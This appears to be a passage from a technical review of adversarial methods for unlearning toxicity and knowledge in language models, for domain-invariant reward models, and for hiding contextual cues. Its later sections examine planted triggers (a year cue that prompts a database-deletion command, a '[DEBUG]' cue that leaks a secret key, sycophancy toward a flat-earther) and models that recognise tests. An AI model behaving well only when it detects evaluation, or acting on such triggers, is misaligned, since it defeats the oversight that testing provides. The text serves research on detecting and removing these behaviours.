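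Some independent evidence also suggests that RMU is weak against toxicity. Atil and colleagues tried an RMU-like loss on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using a different toxicity classifier, and it lowered toxicity by only 2 to 3 per cent. Their own method lowered it by 6 to 24 per cent. It trains a linear probe for toxicity at each of nine layers of the original model, then trains the model to make its features for toxic text orthogonal to every probe's direction. The probes stay fixed, so unlike REPO's adversary, they cannot adapt if the model starts to represent toxicity along a new direction.

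PINT, a method by Shkabrii and colleagues, uses a gentler feature-level objective than RMU. It minimises the dependence between the last-layer features and the next token in the forget set, measured by HSIC as in Obliviator, and penalises changes to the retained features. If a model has to forget that a fictitious author's father was a florist and the mother a game developer, RMU tends to give both parents the same features and hence the same answer. PINT allows the answers to differ as long as the features do not reveal the true ones.

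REPO therefore makes it hard to tell that a text is toxic, while PINT makes it hard to tell which token came next in a particular text. A toxic passage could meet PINT's criterion and still be recognisably toxic. PINT has been applied to personal facts, hazardous knowledge and copyrighted text in models with up to 70 billion parameters, but not to toxicity.

### Beyond the last layer and the small models

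The evidence for REPO comes from GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. Neither had been trained to follow instructions. Sepahvand and colleagues chose small models so that they could study individual layers and neurons, and they argue that the method should scale because it needs only access to the features. They tested REPO only on toxic content, scored by one automated classifier, which can miss veiled abuse or flag harmless slang. None of the later studies discussed here uses REPO as a baseline.

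Experiments on larger models give some reason to worry that erased behavior can be recovered. In *RepSelect*, Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026) tested unlearning on models with 8 to 16 billion parameters. One task was to remove a tendency to write about abusing animals. On Llama-3.1-8B, the strongest existing methods suppressed it as well as the new method did, but relearning completely reversed their effect.

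Sondej and colleagues trace this to where the methods change the weights. They found the 50 directions in which the forget set's activations vary most, which the model also uses heavily for ordinary text. Those directions received 34 per cent of the measured weight change during relearning and 33 to 41 per cent under the existing methods, so relearning could easily reverse the unlearning. The new method avoids these directions, which received about 6 per cent of its weight change. Measuring REPO in the same way would help show whether its advantage on small models is likely to last.

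A more basic concern is that REPO's adversary receives features only from the last block, so it could miss an answer that remains in earlier blocks. It does have an advantage over a loss on the outputs, because it could find an answer that the outputs do not reveal at all. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, prove that the last features can contain such an answer if the output layer does not use the direction in which the answer is stored.

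Reisizadeh and colleagues looked for such information by training a new output layer on the features of each block. They trained it on 80 per cent of the forgotten questions and tested it on the rest. In one example from LLaMA2-7B, the right answer was 2005. After NPO, the model gave 2004, but the new output layer three blocks before the last gave 2005.

Their remedy, PARS, puts an adversary on each of several blocks at once. Each adversary learns to reproduce the forgotten text from its block's features, and the model learns to make all of them fail. Meanwhile, NPO lowers the text's probability and a separate loss preserves performance on the retain set. In a test on forgetting news articles, relearning raised the score for word-for-word recall from 0.9 to 26.8 with PARS, and to 39.5 or more with every other method. The extra adversaries lengthened training from one hour to three. PARS targets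 memorised text and facts, and Reisizadeh and colleagues did not try it on toxicity. But toxicity is also spread over many layers. When Atil and colleagues compared their probes for Llama-3.1-8B, the directions at most pairs of layers had a cosine similarity below 0.5, so an adversary trained on one block may miss much of what the others contain.

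## 2025 and 2026: removing cues about context from language models

REPO hides a difference in content, between abusive and ordinary text. A language model may also respond differently depending on a request's setting, such as its language, its date or signs that someone is testing the model. Two recent methods use an adversary to hide the setting. One helps a model apply human preferences in settings where nobody has collected preference data, and the other tries to remove a cue that triggers bad behaviour.

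### Reward models for settings without human preferences

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The reward model learns from pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one. Such pairs are plentiful in English but scarce in many other languages. Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, treat this scarcity as a domain adaptation problem. Their method, DIAL, needs marked pairs from the source domain but only unmarked responses from the target domain.

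The encoder is Gemma-2B, which turns a prompt and a response into one feature vector. A reward head computes the score from this vector. A small critic reads the same vector and estimates the Wasserstein distance between source and target features, as in Shen and colleagues' method. It compares all the source responses, preferred and rejected alike, with all the target responses. The encoder minimises

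Lpref + λ · (estimated distance)

with λ = 0.01. If r⁺ is the score of the preferred response and r⁻ that of the rejected one, Lpref is the average of −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻) over the source pairs. Scores of 2 and 1 give a loss of 0.313, and equal scores give 0.693. This term preserves the order of the source pairs, but nothing directly protects the order of the target pairs, because the method doesn't know it.

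Wu and Choudhury tested four kinds of transfer. The first three rows below give accuracy in picking the preferred response, where random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The last row gives the rank correlation with human marks.

| Source → target | Source preferences only | DIAL | Trained on target preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| English → Korean, Thai and Chinese | 62.1% | 66.1% | 65.9% |
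| Formal rewrites → original Reddit posts | 67.1% | 70.3% | 72.7% |
| 10 marked pairs → full safety dataset | 84.5% | 92.0% | 99.9% |
| Fragments of arguments → whole essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

In transfer between languages, DIAL did as well as a model trained on preferences in the target language. This test was favourable because the target texts were machine translations of the same Reddit data. Preferred and rejected answers occurred in the same proportions in both domains, so matching the features did not force any errors. In transfer between fragments and essays, which differ in length and structure, DIAL closed only about a seventh of the gap. A simpler method, which also trained the model to write the preferred source responses, had a slightly higher rank correlation of 0.562.

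A smaller experiment tested whether the critic can remove a misleading rule. The model had to find the odd one out among five foods, for example four fruits and a sauce. If the four matching foods are always fruits in training, the rule "choose whatever is not a fruit" always works there, but it fails when the four are vegetables. Averaged over twenty pairs of food categories, accuracy on the target was 31.8 per cent with source preferences alone and 55.9 per cent with DIAL, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

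Wu and Choudhury also used the language model's own latest responses as the target domain. The reward model becomes less reliable as training makes the language model's responses less like the ones that people originally compared. In a test with 227 training prompts, adapting the reward model after every pass through the data made the language model learn faster which requests to refuse.

DIAL's theory is weaker than its results. The paper states that the target error is at most the source error plus a multiple of the Wasserstein distance, with no counterpart to β. This bound fails for two forums with almost identical answers but opposite preferences, because the distance between them is close to 0. The mistake in the proof is replacing pairs with single responses, which discards which response won. Wu and Choudhury do acknowledge that the encoder can learn the wrong rule in practice. For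 example, if the odd one out is a vegetable in the source and a fruit in the target, the encoder can match fruits with vegetables.

DIAL also needs examples from the target domain. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) studies the harder case in which a reward model must work in a new domain without having seen examples from it.

### Hiding the cue behind a bad behaviour

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, passing the test says little about how it will behave in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proposes hiding from the model which of the two settings it is in. The method, regime-blind fine-tuning, applies gradient reversal to the features that the last block computes for the final token. The adversary has two layers with a width of 512 and learns to predict the setting. The language model minimises

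Ltask − λ · Ladv

where Ltask is its ordinary loss on the words of the answer.

Santos-Grueiro tested this on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training only small added matrices (adapters) in the attention layers. In each of three constructed tasks, one cue in the prompt was supposed to trigger a bad reply. Santos-Grueiro raised λ steadily from 0 over 80 training steps and recorded when the bad reply stopped.

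| Behaviour | Cue | Bad reply | Result on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | The user is a "Flat Earther", not a "Scientist" | The Earth is flat | Stopped near λ = 1.0, though the adversary was close to chance from about 0.5 |
| Date trigger | The year is 2026, not 2025 | A command that deletes a database table | Never changed |
| Data leakage | "[DEBUG]" before the question | A secret key | Stopped near λ = 0.83, as the adversary fell to chance |

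Only data leakage on Qwen followed the expected pattern, in which the behaviour ends when the adversary can no longer detect the cue. On Llama, behaviours that had stopped at one value of λ returned at a higher one. Santos-Grueiro suggests that the model began to encode the setting in another way. The instability of adversarial training could also have caused the behaviours to return, and the scan results are consistent with both explanations.

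Because λ and the number of training steps rise together, a change late in the scan could come from either. Santos-Grueiro therefore planned to restart training at fixed values of λ, chosen from the range where each behaviour had changed. For Qwen, the representative values are 0.06 for sycophancy, 0.75 for the date trigger and 0.50 for leakage. The scan did not find a change at any of these values, and the paper gives no results for them. The reruns also use differently scaled adapters, so λ would not have been the only difference.

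### Conflicting reports and coarse scores

The paper's abstract conflicts with its scans on Qwen. The abstract places the change in sycophancy at low λ and implies that a higher λ suppresses the date trigger, but in the scans sycophancy lasted until λ reached about 1.0 and the date trigger never stopped working. The introduction also mentions only one base model, while the experiments use two.

Some of this probably comes from an earlier version, in which sycophancy stopped at λ = 0.06 and the date-triggered behaviour at λ = 0.5. That version also contradicts itself, because its table of outcomes shows the date-triggered behaviour falling from 100 per cent to 0, while the caption says that training "fails to disrupt" it.

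The scores can also make a gradual change in the model look sudden. Each score comes from a fixed prompt, and the model always chooses its most likely next token, so a score can only be 0 or 100 per cent. If the probability of the bad reply fell smoothly from 60 to 40 per cent, the score would drop from 100 to 0 in one step. Santos-Grueiro calls such drops "stability cliffs" and compares them to phase transitions, but these scores would show a cliff even if the model had changed gradually.

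The measures of usefulness are just as weak. In the leakage task, any reply without the key counts as useful, even an empty one, so the usefulness score is 100 per cent minus the leakage score. In the sycophancy task, both scores come from the same prompt. The earlier version reports both as 100 per cent before adversarial training, so a single reply must have contained both "yes" and "no" (perhaps inside a longer word).

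In the leakage task, the key, "KEY=666", appears in none of the training examples that the paper prints, and the replies in those examples are harmless with or without "[DEBUG]", so a model trained only on them would have no key to reveal. If an earlier stage that the paper does not describe taught the model the key, 80 steps of training on harmless replies might have stopped the leak without the adversary. A run of the same length with λ at 0 could test this.

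### A bound on the difference in risk

Santos-Grueiro motivates the method with a bound. Suppose every action has a loss between 0 and B, and call the difference between the model's average losses in the two settings the risk gap. Then

risk gap ≤ B√(2I)

where I is the mutual information between the setting and everything the model has read.

The proof has two main steps. The gap is at most B times the largest difference between the probabilities that the model gives to any set of actions in the two settings. For two equally common settings, that difference is at most √(2I), because the actions cannot contain more information about the setting than the model has read. (The appendix derives 2B√(2I) and then drops the extra 2 as a matter of convention. The smaller bound is correct if the loss is the same in both settings.)

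The bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.1B only if I is at most 0.005 nats. For a balanced yes-or-no cue, this means identifying the setting correctly about 55 per cent of the time. At 0.5 nats, or about 95 per cent accuracy, the bound reaches B, which the gap can never exceed anyway. A cue that always reveals the setting carries 0.69 nats, so the bound doesn't usefully limit the gap for the tasks in these experiments.

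The bound fails when the loss depends on the setting, which the paper allows. Suppose a model always issues a command to delete a database. This causes no loss in a sandbox and a loss of B on a live system. The model's action carries no information about the setting, so if the prompts in the two settings are also identical, I is 0 even though the risk gap is B.

Fine-tuning also cannot change the I in this bound, because the prompt still gives the year as 2026 and the input contains 0.69 nats of information both before and after training. Fine-tuning can only change the information in the features.

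A similar bound holds for those features, but it covers only the next token, whose probabilities the output layer computes from them alone. Every later token in the reply has its own features, and attention in the earlier blocks can bring the cue back into them. Using this bound would also require an upper limit on the information in the features, but the adversary's loss gives only a lower limit.

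### Why behaviour and readability came apart

On Qwen, the adversary performed close to chance from about λ = 0.5, but the model kept answering that the Earth was flat until about λ = 1.0, possibly because invariance doesn't determine which answer the model should give. A model that answered "the Earth is flat" to both scientists and flat-earthers would be perfectly invariant to the user's identity, but its sycophancy score would still be 100 per cent.

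The task loss does not favour the true answer either, because half of the training examples teach the false one. If the features were the same for both users, the lowest loss would come from giving each answer a probability of ½. The model would then state whichever answer was slightly more probable. Unlike REPO, regime-blind fine-tuning has no term that preserves the good behaviour. To extend that behaviour to both users, it would need to hold the model's replies to the scientist fixed and train only the replies to the flat-earther to resemble them.

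The features may also have still contained the cue. The reported accuracy is the adversary's own, not that of a new probe. The sycophancy data consist of only two different strings, each repeated 60 times. If their two feature vectors differ at all, some linear classifier can separate them perfectly. An adversary at chance on this data may not have been trained enough to keep up with changes in the encoder.

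The adversary may also have been applied at the wrong token. The training strings include the answer, so their final token comes after "sphere" or "flat", but the model chooses between those words earlier, at the end of the question. If the adversary received the final token of the whole string, as the description suggests, it did not directly penalize the features that determined the choice.

The opposite mismatch appeared in the paper's earlier version, where the date-triggered reply stopped but the adversary could still identify the year with accuracy well above chance. This is easier to explain, because a model can carry information without acting on it. Suppose the safe command has a probability of 0.9 in 2025 and 0.6 in 2026. A model that always picks the more likely command is safe in both years, even though the year can be inferred from the probabilities. If it sampled its replies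 instead, it would be unsafe 40 per cent of the time in 2026. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a model always chooses the same answer, yet the score of another answer determines the hidden variable exactly.

Experiments that alter a network's internal features confirm that information readable from those features may have little effect. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets correctly. A probe could estimate nesting depth from the features, but deleting the directions it used barely affected accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random attention link lowered it by about one point. The deleted directions may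 still have helped earlier in the computation, since other tests linked them to where the model attends.

Information can also affect a model's output in layers where a probe barely detects it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count objects, then copied the features of one object from an image with two objects into an image with one. In the middle layers, this could change the answer from one to two, although probes predicted the count poorly from such features. In the final layers, probes predicted it with over 90 per cent accuracy, but copying the features no longer changed the answer.

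Even a successful probe does not identify the features that drive behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. Removing features changed the model's behaviour in 17.6 per cent of cases when they were chosen partly by how strongly they were active, nearly three times as often as when they were the features most aligned with the probe.

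### From one planted cue to ordinary models

Santos-Grueiro describes the three tasks as deliberately minimal and claims only that the method makes it harder, not impossible, for a model to depend on the setting. Two models, 80 training steps and a few fixed prompts are too little evidence even for this modest claim. The tasks also gave the adversary pairs of prompts that differed in a single known cue. Developers who want to hide from a model whether it is being tested have no such pairs. Their test prompts differ from real requests in topic, length, style and much else, so an adversary would push the model to hide all these differences, including ones it needs to answer well.

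Models usually don't recognise tests from a single cue. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, studied six models with between 1 and about 14 billion parameters. The smaller ones recognised tests by the format of the prompt, while the larger ones often reasoned about the situation as a whole. Combining prompt rewriting with shifts to the model's features changed its behaviour on about 71 per cent of 200 prompts that it had strongly recognised as tests. Either change alone had a smaller effect.

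Some replies should depend on the setting. A model needs today's date to work out whether a contract has expired, and it couldn't do so if an adversary had actually removed the year from the model's last features. The usefulness tests for regime-blind fine-tuning would not detect this damage, because none of them includes a question whose right answer depends on the cue.
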